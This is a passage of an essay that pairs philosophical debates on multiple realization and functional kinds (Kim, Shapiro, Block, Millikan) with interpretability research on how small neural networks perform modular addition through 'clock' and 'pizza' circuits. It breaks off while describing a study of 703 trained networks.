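McClamrock also points out that one mechanism can serve different functions in different settings. The same DNA sequence can be a different gene at a different place in the genome. When a transistor switches on inside a computer, the change in voltage matters and the brief burst of high-frequency noise is irrelevant, but in a radio signal generator the noise may be what matters. Someone who examines a component in isolation may therefore be unable to tell which of its properties are part of the mechanism for its function.

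### Shapiro's dilemma

Lawrence Shapiro turned the question about overlap into a dilemma in his 2000 paper "Multiple Realizations", which Rosenberg (2001) quotes and criticizes in *On Multiple Realization and the Special Sciences*. If the realizers of a function all perform it by means of the same causally relevant feature, they are not really different realizers. One can then reduce the function to that feature, and the special science has no laws of its own. If the realizers differ in causally relevant ways, one can say nothing about all of them except that they perform the function. That is true by definition, so the special science has no empirical laws at all.

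Shapiro uses the eye as an example. Camera eyes, such as ours, form an image with a single lens, while insects have compound eyes. He argues that if the two kinds work by different mechanisms, then eyes as such have only seeing in common.

The dilemma challenges step 4 because Kim's opponents must say whether their realizers really differ. But Kim could accept either answer, since the function reduces if the realizers are alike and there are no general laws about it if they differ.

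Block discusses a possible counterexample to Kim's objection, due to Hartry Field. Rigid bodies obey general laws of mechanics, yet different forces hold glass and ice in shape, so rigidity seems to be a multiply realized property with real laws. Block thinks Kim has a good reply. The general laws concern ideal rigidity, which is purely geometrical. They apply to any body whose points keep fixed distances from one another, whatever holds it together. The conditions under which a real body stops being rigid do depend on the forces inside it, and they differ between glass and ice.

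A generalization that follows from a definition can still be surprising. Kitcher explains why genes on different chromosomes are inherited independently by describing a process in which paired objects exchange segments and then separate, with one from each pair passed on. In any such process, the outcome for one pair is independent of the outcome for another, whatever the objects are made of. This is a good explanation, but we establish the general claim by deriving it from the definition of the process, not by examining samples. Projectibility is irrelevant here because nobody needs evidence from one realizer to support the claim about another.

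Shapiro himself argues that functional categories are useful even without laws. Biologists learn which features of the camera eye matter for seeing by comparing it with the compound eye, and they use the category "eye" to decide what to compare. Rosenberg replies that this gives up what the defenders of psychology wanted, which was for its categories to explain things and not only to group things that need explaining. In *The Autonomy of Psychology and Beyond*, a later post about their 2016 book, Shapiro and Thomas Polger argue that even if psychological processes were multiply realizable, this could not be the general reason for having special sciences, since meteorology, geology and chemistry need a justification too.

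Rosenberg's main objection is that Shapiro underestimates how often realizers differ. Natural selection favors variants for their effects, so it cannot separate structures that have the same effects. If two molecules copy themselves equally well, selection favors neither, and the differences add up as molecules combine into larger systems. Competition adds to these differences. Each new trait becomes part of the environment of other organisms, which then evolve a response, so the demands on a trait keep changing. Rosenberg thinks it overwhelmingly probable that the realizers of a biological function will come to differ in ways that matter causally.

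Rosenberg's example is the gene. "All genes are made of DNA" seemed true until biologists discovered retroviruses, whose genes are RNA. He thinks even the broader generalization that all genes are nucleic acids fails, because he counts prions, proteins that pass their shape on to other proteins, as carriers of heredity. He concludes that generalizations about how organisms perform a function hold only for a time, although in biology that can mean millions of years. He expects the mechanisms of thought to vary much more than those of heredity, because thought is more complex.

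If Rosenberg is right, Shapiro's first case is rare in biology. But this doesn't help Kim's opponents much, because the more the realizers differ, the better the support for step 4. Rosenberg himself says that defenders of the special sciences will need a new account of how those sciences explain things without laws.

### The Disney principle

Block starts from much the same facts about evolution but is more hopeful about functional kinds. His Disney principle is that the laws of nature limit the ways of making something that fits a given description. The name refers to Walt Disney's films, where teacups think and talk, whereas a real thinker needs more structure than a teacup has. A simple logic gate can be built out of transistors or, in one of Block's examples, out of cats, mice and cheese, but there may be far fewer ways to build a thinker. Block guesses that nothing made entirely of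 liquid or gas could think, and that there may be only two workable designs. One applies explicit rules, like a conventional computer program, and the other adjusts the connections in a large network of simple units.

He therefore rejects the strong form of step 4 that Kim needs. The realizers of a mental state may differ, but they are unlikely to be wholly dissimilar, because the same limits apply to all of them.

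Block adds that evolution, learning and design tend to give things with the same job similar features. Pens made of very different materials, for example, all resist dissolving in ink. Without natural limits, these pressures produce only superficial similarities, and Block says there are no deep scientific laws of pens. But if a function is hard to perform, evolution has few ways to achieve it, and separate lineages may end up with the same structures, including some that were never useful in themselves. An eye has to carry light to a sensitive surface without losing the information in it, and few materials are transparent enough to do this. So one can expect eyes that evolved separately to share more than the ability to see.

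This gives Block a reply to Kim about Martians. If evolution linked sudden pains with anxiety in humans, we have some reason to expect the same link in other evolved creatures. But he warns that such arguments are easy to invent. Pain that distracts an animal may help it by making it deal with the cause, but someone with a sprained ankle who is running from a bear would do better to ignore the ankle. For most traits, biologists don't know whether selection favored them or they are by-products of something else. The Disney principle would apply in either case, since limits on how to build an organism affect its by-products too.

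Block then separates the properties that we should expect to project from those that we should not. The first, which he calls D properties (for design and Disney), result from selection, learning or design working within natural limits. The second, realization properties, are peculiarities of a particular mechanism.

Block's main example of a D property comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard. Suppose you eat an unfamiliar fruit and like it. The less similar another fruit is to the first, the less likely you are to choose it. Shepard found that this likelihood falls along an exponential curve as the psychological distance between the items grows. His data range from pigeons' perception of color to people's perception of Morse code. He also showed that a good engineer would build the same curve into a creature, given a few simple assumptions about its needs and surroundings. Block would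 expect to find the curve in the next evolved creature anyone studies, and even in an all-purpose artificial intelligence.

Block's example of a realization property is a pain that some American pilots felt in the Second World War. In unpressurized planes their sinuses expanded, and they felt pain in teeth that dentists had earlier worked on without a local anesthetic. Evolution can hardly have selected for this, because it occurs in conditions that our ancestors never met. Similarly, people who have lost a hand may feel a touch on the missing hand when something touches their cheek, because the brain areas that receive signals from the hand and the cheek are next to each other. A creature with a different kind of brain would probably show neither effect, but Block doesn't rule it out, since there may be few ways to build a creature that feels pain.

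Whether perception is a kind therefore depends on what one wants to predict. It is a kind for projecting Shepard's curve, but much less of one for predicting where an amputee will feel a touch. Block concludes that kinds are relative and come in degrees. Robertson (2021), in *Autonomy generalised; or, Why doesn't physics matter more?*, similarly treats the independence of the special sciences as a matter of degree.

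Block supports the relativity of kinds with Donald Davidson's variation on Goodman's "grue" example. An "emerire" is either an emerald discovered before 2000 or a sapphire not discovered by then. Emeralds are green and sapphires are typically blue, so "all emerires are grue" is arguably projectible, although "all emeralds are grue" is not. Whether "grue" is suitable for induction thus depends on the hypothesis in which it appears. Similarly, one finding about the researcher's fifty networks might carry over to a new adder while another might not.

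Kim has two good replies to the Shepard example. The first is that Shepard's curve can nearly be derived. Block admits that one could discover it largely by thought, and that it is therefore not a model for most of experimental psychology. Still, the derivation needs assumptions about the creature's environment, so the curve does not follow from the definition of perception alone. The second reply is that the evidence supports a claim about evolved perceivers, not about perceivers in general. Block partly agrees, because he doubts that there is a science of all possible perception, but he still thinks perception is a scientific kind with many realizers.

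Block and Rosenberg agree that selection acts on what a structure does, regardless of how it does it. They differ over how many different structures can perform a given function. If there are many, evolution will eventually produce very different ones, as Rosenberg expects, but if there are few, it will keep producing the same ones. The number probably varies from one function to another, and nobody currently knows it for thought. Block says that we don't know how tightly the possible structures are limited, and so don't know how far Kim is wrong.

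### Kinds with a history

Millikan (1999), in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*, agrees with Kim that there is no single science of pain or of thought (step 7). She argues that the psychologies of humans, apes, Martians and robots would have to be separate sciences. But Kim holds that the members of a kind must be alike in the properties that give them their causal powers, whereas Millikan thinks there must be a reason why the members are alike, and that this reason can lie in their history.

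We can generalize about some kinds even if their members share no history. A chemist who has measured the boiling point of one pure sample of diethyl ether knows the boiling point of diethyl ether, because every sample has the same structure and is subject to the same laws of nature. Jadeite and nephrite also share many properties, but they have them for different reasons. If someone correctly predicts a property of jadeite from a sample of nephrite, nothing the two minerals have in common explains the success.

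Cats, by contrast, are alike because they descend from other cats. Millikan calls such groupings historical kinds. Their members resemble one another because of copying and exposure to the same surroundings. Copying is imperfect, so there are exceptions, such as Manx cats, which have no tails. Historical kinds need not be biological, and her best example is a car, the 1969 Plymouth Valiant. The manufacturer built every Valiant from one plan, with the same materials and similar machines. Someone who knew a few of them could predict that another, if not kept in a garage, would rust in the fenders long before the rest of the body.

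A functional kind has no common structure or history to support generalizations about its members. If a complicated set of causal relations defines pain, humans and Martians in pain will both satisfy all of it, but only because the definition requires it. We cannot infer that they are alike in any other way. Millikan compares this to using one mathematical model for both economic bargaining and the evolution of animal behavior. The equations may fit both subjects, but a new fact about bargaining is not evidence about animals.

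David Papineau and Graham Macdonald suggested that different mechanisms can lead from the same input to the same output because natural selection favored each of them for doing so. Millikan accepts this as an explanation of how one function comes to have several realizers, but denies that it gives any reason to expect further similarities among them. Fish, penguins, alligators and otters swim with very similar motions using different bones and muscles, but frogs swim underwater quite differently from fish. Unrelated species in similar conditions sometimes resemble each other, and she treats these resemblances as useful comparisons, not as laws.

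Her swimming example might help Block more than she allows. If the function is to move through water, then similar motions are a further similarity that the function does not guarantee, and the physics of water may explain it. The frog shows that there is more than one way to swim, so the physics does not set strict limits. The example seems to support a weak projection from one swimmer to another, the kind Block's graded view permits.

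The philosopher Richard Boyd's view of kinds falls between defining them by chemical makeup and defining them by descent. He holds, in an account Millikan discusses, that a kind can be a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because of an underlying cause. Either some of the properties make the others more likely, or some mechanism maintains them all. Boyd calls this homeostasis, by analogy with how a body keeps its temperature steady. A member can lack some of the properties, and the kind's boundaries can be vague. His main example is biological species, and he mentions interbreeding as one of the processes that keep their members similar.

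Millikan replies that interbreeding can't fully explain why species remain stable, since species that reproduce without sex are stable too. She also finds Boyd unclear about where the cause operates. If it operates within each member, unrelated creatures on a distant planet could belong to the same species as us, as long as the same properties supported one another in them. If it operates across a population, through copying and selection, they could not. She favors the second account, though she admits she isn't sure whether she is interpreting Boyd or criticizing him.

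On the first reading of Boyd, a functional kind could be projectible across systems with no shared history, if performing the function tended to bring other properties with it. On Millikan's view, the systems' histories would have to be connected. She excludes robots from human psychology on the assumption that nobody copied their design from humans, so she would not rule out all robots.

The researcher's fifty networks look something like the Valiants. Each began from different random numbers, but she presumably trained them all with one program and one set of sums. On Millikan's view, that gives her a reason to project from forty-nine of them to the fiftieth. That reason extends to her colleague's network only if the two laboratories used the same program or copied theirs from a common source.

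But a common history doesn't guarantee a common method. Millikan notes that people multiply in their heads in different ways, depending on which facts they remember easily and which strategies they find natural. They get the same answers by different procedures even though they belong to one species and often had similar schooling. She regards this as real multiple realization and attributes it to the accidents of learning. Neural networks also learn, and their random starting weights are a similar accident.

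### Two tests for a functional kind

These replies suggest two tests for any generalization about a functional kind. The first is whether it adds anything to the kind's definition. Papineau remarks that every hot-water heater has a thermostat, though manufacturers build thermostats in many ways, and this looks like a law about a multiply realized kind. But Millikan grew up with a heater that had no thermostat, a tank over a coal furnace. The generalization is false if that tank counts as a hot-water heater, and true by definition if the tank doesn't count because it has no thermostat. Either way, we learn nothing about heaters that we could project to new ones.

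The second test is whether a common cause explains why the generalization holds for different realizers. Causes of different kinds also support projections of different reach:

| Generalization | Common cause | Where to expect it |
|---|---|---|
| Unsheltered 1969 Valiants rust first in the fenders | One plan and one manufacturer | Other 1969 Valiants |
| Old dental pain can return when the sinuses expand | Inherited human wiring | Humans, and perhaps close relatives |
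| Pens do not dissolve in ink | Design for one purpose | Anything that people make to write with ink |
| Eyes have a transparent part | Few materials carry light without losing information | Eyes that evolved or were built under similar conditions |

The third and fourth generalizations are the ones that count against Kim, because they hold across different mechanisms. He could say that the real kinds are "things designed for writing" and "light-gathering organs under earthlike conditions", which are narrower than the functional words suggest. But neither of those kinds has a single mechanism, and he argued that evidence carries over from one case to another only if they share a mechanism or something close to it.

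The researcher's deletion result passes the first test, since a network can add correctly yet fail after losing a tenth of its units. On the second test, she has at least two possible common causes. If her training program produces the slack, she should expect it in other networks trained the same way. If networks can add in only a few ways, and all of them leave slack, she should expect it in her colleague's network however it was trained. She could not determine which explanation is right by testing more networks from her own program. She would need to repeat the deletion on adders from unrelated programs, preferably including some that she knows work by a different method.

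## How do the clock and pizza circuits add numbers?

To repeat the deletion that way, the researcher would need adders that she knows work by different methods, and two papers seem to describe some. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found that a small network adds numbers by adding angles, much as the hour hand of a clock does. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that a similar network instead averages points inside a circle. They called the first circuit the clock and the second the pizza.

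*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) has since disputed the contrast, arguing that both circuits carry out the same abstract algorithm. *On the geometry and topology of representations* makes a similar case. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports evidence of the clock in three large language models, and *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) extends it to modular multiplication.

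### Adding angles

Both circuits first place the numbers around a circle. In arithmetic modulo 12, the simplest arrangement puts the number *a* at an angle of 30° × *a*, so 1 is at 30°, 3 at 90° and 10 at 300°. The network's embedding contains each point's coordinates, the cosine and sine of its angle.

The spacing between consecutive numbers depends on the frequency. A network that uses frequency *k* puts *a* at the angle 2πka/n, so each step from one number to the next covers *k*/*n* of a full turn. At frequency 5 on a circle of 12, for example, 0 and 1 are 150° apart. If *w* is the angle of one step, 2πk/n, then *a* is at the angle *wa*.

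To work out 10 + 3, the clock circuit adds 300° and 90° to get 390°. That is one full turn plus 30°, and the number at 30° is 1. But the network has only coordinates to work with, so it needs the standard formulas for the cosine and sine of a sum:

cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(wa + wb) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The point for 10 is (0.5, −0.87) and the point for 3 is (0, 1). The first formula gives 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87, and the second gives −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The point (0.87, 0.5) is at 30°, the correct angle for the sum.

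The network then gives each candidate answer *c* a logit that depends on how far *c* is from this point around the circle:

clock logit = cos(w(a + b − c))

For 10 + 3, the right answer, 1, gets a score of 1. Its neighbors, 0 and 2, score 0.87, and 7, on the opposite side of the circle, scores −1.

On larger circles, the highest-scoring wrong answer scores much closer to the right one. Nanda and colleagues used a modulus of 113, where an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.99 at frequency 35. The network adds up the scores from several circles, which gives the right answer a clear lead because only the right answer scores 1 on all of them.

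Their network was a one-layer transformer, a small version of the networks behind today's language models. They trained it on 30% of the possible pairs to study "grokking", in which a network first memorizes its training examples and only much later starts to get new ones right. The trained network used five frequencies, and a weighted sum of five clock logits accounted for 95% of the variation in its logits. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the network's error sharply, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. Four more networks, trained from other seeds, used the same method with three or four frequencies each, and the frequencies differed from seed to seed. Networks that share a circuit can therefore still differ, but a difference in frequency is hardly the type that Kim's argument needs.

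The formulas for a sum multiply a coordinate of one input by a coordinate of the other. A layer that only takes weighted sums of its inputs can't compute these products, but attention can, because it multiplies the information it moves by proportions that also depend on the inputs. Nanda and colleagues found that two of their network's four attention heads (units that each compute their own proportions) produce the products for one frequency each. The other two only strengthen the embeddings. The hidden layer must therefore produce the products for the other three frequencies, and the 2023 paper does not explain how. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) say in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that the hidden layer remained a black box in this account.

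### Averaging points

The pizza circuit uses the same circles, but it takes the point halfway between the two inputs. For 10 and 3, the coordinates of this midpoint are (0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.25 and (−0.87 + 1)/2 = 0.07. The midpoint is inside the circle, about 0.26 from the center, in the direction of 15°. The network then doubles this angle to 30°, so the answer is again 1.

Doubling works because the midpoint of two points on a circle always lies on the line through the center at half the sum of their angles. For 10 and 3, half of 390° is 195°. The midpoint is on the other side of the center, at 15°, but doubling 15° gives 30° and doubling 195° gives 390°, which is the same direction. Six pairs of numbers add up to 1 modulo 12, and all six midpoints lie on this line. The midpoint of 0 and 1 is near the rim at 15°, and that of 6 and 7 is near the rim at 195°. Each answer therefore corresponds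 to two opposite slices of the disc, which give the pizza circuit its name.

The method fails for numbers directly opposite each other on the circle. The point for 1 is at 30° and the point for 7 is at 210°, so their midpoint is the center, which has no direction to double. The midpoints of 2 and 8 and of 3 and 9 are also at the center, but the three sums are different (8, 10 and 0). The clock circuit can still add these pairs because it adds the angles, and 30° + 210° = 240°, the position of 8.

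This weakness appears as an extra factor in the formula for the logits:

pizza logit = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor is the distance of the midpoint from the center. For 10 and 3 it is 0.26, so the right answer scores 0.26 and its neighbors score 0.22. The right answer still scores highest, but its lead is about a quarter of what it is under the clock formula. The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so the factor is zero and every candidate scores zero. With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but for the worst pairs the factor shrinks the scores to about 3% of their full size.

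A network can compute an average with weighted sums alone. To double the direction, it also needs absolute values, but it doesn't have to multiply the inputs by each other. A hidden layer that replaces negative numbers with zero can produce the absolute value of a number *x* from two units. One unit receives *x* and the other receives −x. One of them always outputs zero, so their sum is |x|. Zhong and colleagues point out that |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly equal to cos 2t for every angle *t*. At 15°, for example, the left side is 0.71 and the right side is 0.87.

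Trained networks combine many more terms. In one network that Zhong and colleagues analyzed, a single circle involved 44 hidden units. According to Yip and colleagues, each unit responds most strongly when the midpoint lies in a particular direction, and it raises the scores of the answers at about twice that angle. The preferred directions are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so adding up the units' outputs is like estimating the area under a curve with thin rectangles, one per unit. The exact area is proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)). In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the estimate was off by 3 to 5%.

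### Two networks at *n* = 59

Zhong and colleagues compared two one-layer transformers that they had trained on 80% of the 3,481 pairs. Model A has constant attention, so it always combines the two inputs in the same proportions and cannot use attention to multiply them. Model B has ordinary attention. They conclude that Model A uses the pizza circuit and Model B the clock. (The opening of section 4 of their paper swaps the two labels by mistake.)

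| | Model A (pizza) | Model B (clock) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Constant | Learned |
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with six embedding directions kept | 91.4% | 100% |

Gradient symmetricity measures whether the two inputs influence a logit in the same way. It compares the directions in which a small shift of each input's embedding would raise the logit fastest. These directions are the same in the pizza circuit, where only the average of the two embeddings matters. They usually differ in the clock circuit, because the effect of shifting one embedding depends on where the other one is.

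Under the pizza formula, the logit of the correct answer depends on the difference between the inputs. Distance irrelevance measures how much this logit varies among input pairs with the same difference, relative to its variation over all pairs. A value near 0 means that the difference almost determines the logit, and a value near 1 means that it has little effect. Zhong and colleagues found that pizzas typically score below 0.4 and clocks above.

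Neither measure is decisive alone. Model A first adds the two embeddings, apart from a bypass that carries the second input forward again, so its gradients were almost certain to be symmetric. High symmetricity is therefore good evidence against a clock, but it doesn't show what the network does instead. Zhong and colleagues rely on distance irrelevance to identify a pizza, but a high value doesn't prove that a network is a clock. They also tried networks without attention that put the two embeddings side by side instead of adding them. These scored very high, but the logits of one they examined only resembled a clock's and did not match them.

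A more direct test compares the formulas with the logits. Zhong and colleagues isolated three of Model A's circles in turn, at frequencies 17, 3 and 44, by discarding every direction in the embedding except the two that contained the circle. Each time, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in all the logits and the clock formula for about 75%. The 75% does not mean that Model A uses the clock formula for three-quarters of its computation, because the formulas differ by only one factor and the clock formula would account for roughly 80% of the variation even in a network that followed the pizza formula perfectly.

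The isolated circles also failed where the theory predicts. Model A's accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between the inputs, while Model B's did not depend on the difference. With one circle, Model A got 32.8% of all sums right. With the six directions that vary most, enough for three circles, it got 91.4%, though a footnote in the paper gives 99.7% for the three main circles without explaining the discrepancy. With a single circle left, Model B's logits varied with the sum of the inputs, which the clock formula does not predict. The paper conjectures that the circuit's last step, choosing among the answers, becomes unreliable when the other circles are missing.

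### Help from a second circle

Using several circles reduces the pizza circuit's problem with opposite pairs, since two numbers that are opposite at one frequency are usually not opposite at another. Zhong and colleagues also found a more specific remedy, an extra circle at twice the frequency of a main one, which they call an accompanying pizza. Modulo 12, doubling the frequency moves 1 to 60° and 7 to 420°, which is also 60°. The two opposite numbers now coincide, so their midpoint is on the rim. The network favors the answer opposite this midpoint, at 240°, which on the original circle is the position of 8, the right answer.

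Each of Model A's three main circles had a companion of this type. The companions seemed to matter little by the end of training, since Model A still got 99.7% of sums right without them. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the companions form early to handle the opposite pairs, then fade because of weight decay, which steadily shrinks a network's weights during training.

Yip and colleagues found that the doubled frequency can substantially affect the logits, even where it has little effect on the answers. They also trained networks with constant attention at *n* = 59, and they expected the logits to follow the pizza formula. But in their main example, the clock formula accounted for 98% of the variation in the logits and the pizza formula for only 86%. When they looked only at the part of the hidden layer's output that comes from absolute values, the pizza formula accounted for 99% of the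 variation and the clock formula for 85%.

The doubled frequency explains the reversal. It raises the right answer's score when the inputs are nearly opposite, where the pizza score is weakest, and lowers it a little when the inputs are close together. The total score therefore depends less on the difference between the inputs, and the logits look more like a clock's. Yip and colleagues used much weaker weight decay than Zhong and colleagues (0.01 versus 2), which might be why their networks retained more of this correction.

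Even with the full set of logits, which contains far more information than the answers, someone sorting networks by mechanism can misidentify the circuit unless they examine how the network produces those logits.

### What decides between the circuits

To find out when each circuit appears, Zhong and colleagues trained many transformers that mixed constant and ordinary attention in different proportions. They call this proportion the attention rate, which is 0 for Model A and 1 for Model B. They also varied the width, the number of coordinates in each embedding, from 32 to 512, and discarded the minority of runs that failed to reach 100% accuracy on pairs held back from training.

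Among the one-layer networks with circular embeddings, most were pizzas at low attention rates and clocks at high ones, with a fairly clear boundary between them. The boundary moved to higher attention rates as the networks became wider. Zhong and colleagues suggest that width helps the ordinary layers more than it helps attention, because each attention proportion is a single number regardless of the network's width.

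Attention makes a clock possible but does not guarantee one. Zhong and colleagues trained networks of width 1,024 with ordinary attention and, after several tries, obtained a pizza with a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 99.5%. In another network with ordinary attention, they saw a pizza-like pattern early in training that gradually disappeared.

If the researcher gave all fifty of her networks the same width and type of attention, most of them probably lie on one side of the boundary, and she may have observed only one circuit. Her colleague's network could lie on the other side because of a design choice that has nothing to do with addition. She would learn more by asking about its width and attention than by checking more of its sums.

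Some of the trained networks fell between the two groups. Zhong and colleagues suggest that these may be hybrids, in which some circles work as clocks and others as pizzas, though they do not analyze one to confirm this. Kim allowed that a single system could have alternative mechanisms. A hybrid network would be such a system, and his local reduction would need a law for each circle or a law for the mixture.

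The evidence for parallel copies of one circuit is stronger. Model A ran three main pizzas side by side. In the network with 44 hidden units on one circle, nearly every hidden unit belonged to a single pizza, and the pizzas hardly interfered with one another. The copies complement one another, because each covers pairs that are nearly opposite on another's circle. If the researcher's networks are pizzas, deleting a whole circle could therefore do much more damage than deleting the same number of units from several circles.

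### Networks with no circle

This comparison leaves out most of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained, because their embeddings failed a test for forming circles. A network scores 100% if its embeddings follow a single wave, as one counts from 0 to 58, along each of the four directions in which they vary most. The threshold was 99.5%, and Models A and B scored about 99.8%.

| Layers | Share of networks that passed |
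|---|---|
| 1 | 34.31% |
| 2 | 9.95% |
| 3 | 11.55% |
| 4 | 6.08% |

In some of the other networks, the numbers lay roughly along a line, and in some they followed a looping curve in three dimensions. These networks also added perfectly. Zhong and colleagues left how they add to future work, but note that such networks are more common at greater depth and also appear at low attention rates.

Some of the networks that failed the strict threshold may be ordinary clocks or pizzas. If a network has two circles of nearly equal size, the analysis can blend them, so that no single direction follows one wave. But lines and three-dimensional loops do not appear to be blended circles, and so few of the deeper networks passed that blending would have to be very common to account for the rest.

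The clock and the pizza are therefore not the only ways networks add. The full list is still open, like that of pain's realizers, so testing the deletion on clocks and pizzas would not show its effect on a network whose method nobody has identified.

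## Are clock and pizza two mechanisms or one?

If the researcher deleted units from one clock and one pizza and both still added correctly, she would have evidence from two mechanisms only if the circuits really differ. Kim's argument also depends on that difference, because he claims only that evidence fails to carry over between *dissimilar* realizers. The two 2025 papers that dispute this difference come largely from one group at McGill University. McCracken and colleagues extend their single abstract algorithm to plain multilayer networks, and *On the geometry and topology of representations* goes further, arguing that the clock circuit does not arise in practice.

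### Neurons that add two waves

Both papers start from the weighted sum in each hidden unit, or neuron, before negative values become zero. This sum is the neuron's preactivation. McCracken and colleagues propose that the preactivation is usually one wave in *a* plus one wave in *b*, at the same frequency:

preactivation = cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

Here *w* is again the angle of one step around the circle, and the phases φ and ψ set where each wave peaks. In this simple-neuron model, the neuron raises or lowers the score of each answer *c* in proportion to cos(wc + φ + ψ). A neuron whose waves peak at *a* = 3 and *b* = 4 therefore raises the score of the answer 7 the most.

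The model contains no products of the two inputs. Nanda and colleagues had described neurons with waves in *a* + *b*, which require products, but McCracken and colleagues found that two separate waves fit the first hidden layer better. They trained ten networks at each of many combinations of learning rate and weight decay, then replaced the neurons' preactivations with fitted waves. At a large share of these settings, the networks still got every sum right. Some neurons in narrow networks also had a weaker second frequency, which faded as the layers became wider.

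Neurons with different frequencies are more alike than they look. On a circle of 12, a wave at frequency 5 rises and falls five times as *a* goes from 0 to 11. Each step of 1 moves the wave's angle by 150°, so a step of 5 moves it by 750°, which is two full turns plus 30°. If we list the numbers in steps of 5 (0, 5, 10, 3, 8, 1, 6, 11, 4, 9, 2, 7), the same wave rises and falls only once. This reordering is called remapping, and it gives every such neuron a frequency of 1. The right step is the number that, multiplied by the frequency, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by the size of the circle. For frequency 17 on Model A's circle of 59, the step is 7, because 7 × 17 = 119 = 2 × 59 + 1.

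McCracken and colleagues remapped one neuron from each of three networks (a plain network, Model A and Model B) and got the same single wave from all three. This shows that a difference in frequency amounts to relabeling the inputs. We can't conclude from it whether Model B is a clock, because they held *b* fixed at 5, and a wave in *a* + *b* is then also a single wave in *a*.

### Approximate cosets

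At frequency 4 on a circle of 12, each number is 120° from the next, so 0, 3, 6 and 9 land on the same point. This set is called a coset, and the other two are {1, 4, 7, 10} and {2, 5, 8, 11}. A neuron at frequency 4 responds the same way to every member of a coset, so its output depends only on a number's remainder when divided by 3.

At frequency 5, no two numbers share a point, but some are close together. The numbers 2, 7, 0, 5 and 10 are at −60°, −30°, 0°, 30° and 60°. A wave that peaks at 0 has the values 0.5, 0.87, 1, 0.87 and 0.5 at these numbers, and is zero or negative at all the others. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. Its members are a few steps of 5 apart, and the neuron responds to them similarly but not identically.

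Exact cosets are enough for modular addition if the modulus has suitable factors. For example, the Chinese Remainder Theorem implies that the remainders of a number from 0 to 11 on division by 3 and by 4 determine the number. To add 10 and 3 modulo 12, note that their sum leaves a remainder of 1 on division by either 3 or 4. The numbers from 0 to 11 that leave 1 are 1, 4, 7 and 10 for division by 3, and 1, 5 and 9 for division by 4. Only 1 is on both lists, so 10 + 3 is 1 modulo 12.

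Because 59 is prime, a network adding modulo 59 can only use approximate cosets. Each frequency gives high scores to a group of answers that includes the right one. The groups differ between frequencies, so a wrong answer that scores well at one frequency usually scores badly at another. When the network adds up the scores from a few frequencies, the right answer has the highest total. McCracken and colleagues call this the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. They found further evidence by training 5,000 networks on sums modulo 66, which has the factors 2, 3 and 11. All the designs they tried favored frequencies that give exact cosets.

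McCracken and colleagues compare their algorithm to breadth-first search, which explores a network of linked points by visiting all the neighbors of one point before moving further out. Programmers can store the points still to be visited in different ways and still be using breadth-first search. Similarly, McCracken and colleagues allow that "very different" clock and pizza circuits could compute the waves. Kim could accept this, since realizers that follow one general strategy may still differ in ways that matter for induction.

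It is a real discovery that so many networks use a few frequencies and combine the scores, because a network could in principle store all 3,481 sums as a table, without waves. Two points in McCracken and colleagues' account could still make the shared strategy seem trivial. First, they prove that simple neurons are active only on approximate cosets, but they acknowledge that any wave-shaped neuron would satisfy the theorem. Second, they place the algorithm at what the neuroscientist David Marr called the computational level, which concerns what problem a system solves and not how, and networks that solve the same problem share that much by definition.

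### The disc and the torus

The stronger claim, that clocks and pizzas have the same circuit, depends on a theorem in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. The theorem applies to the group of all first-layer neurons in a network that share a frequency. For each pair of inputs, we can treat the group's preactivations as the coordinates of a point. With a modulus of 59 there are 3,481 points, and the theorem describes the shape they form.

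Suppose first that the two phases match in every neuron, so that φ = ψ. The preactivation can then be rewritten:

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = (cos wa + cos wb) cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) sin φ

The inputs now appear only in the two sums in brackets, which are twice the coordinates of the midpoint between *a* and *b*. However many neurons there are, the points lie on a flat disc, the same disc as in the pizza circuit. If the phases vary independently, the neurons depend on all four coordinates separately, and the points form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, with a separate point for each pair of angles. Adding the coordinates of *a* to those of *b* turns the torus into the disc, so the disc is a linear projection of the torus.

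A clock would give neither shape. As Zhong and colleagues describe it, attention adds the angles before the hidden layer, so all pairs with the same sum should land on the same point of a circle. The theorem rules this out only because it assumes simple neurons, which contain no products. We therefore have to examine networks with ordinary attention to find out whether their neurons are simple.

The McGill group did this with Model B, the network that Zhong and colleagues had presented as a clock and published online. For its neurons at frequency 21, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the preactivations, and the points formed a disc that looked almost the same as Model A's. A network without attention that adds the two embeddings also gave a disc. One that puts the embeddings side by side gave a torus, with about 25% of the variation in each of four directions.

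Model B's neurons also respond most strongly when the two inputs are close together on the circle, although Zhong and colleagues had treated dependence on the difference between the inputs as a sign of a pizza. A lemma in their paper helps to explain why this dependence is so common. Any symmetric weighted sum of the two inputs' cosines and sines contains the factor cos(w(a − b)/2), which is zero when the inputs are opposite each other. A network that combines the inputs evenly before the hidden layer therefore has the pizza's weakness on opposite inputs.

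### The 703 networks

One published clock could be unusual, so the group also trained networks on sums modulo 59, using constant attention, ordinary attention, and the two designs without attention. According to the paper's main text, there were 703 networks across the four designs, but according to its appendix there were 703 of each, which would make 2,812 in total.

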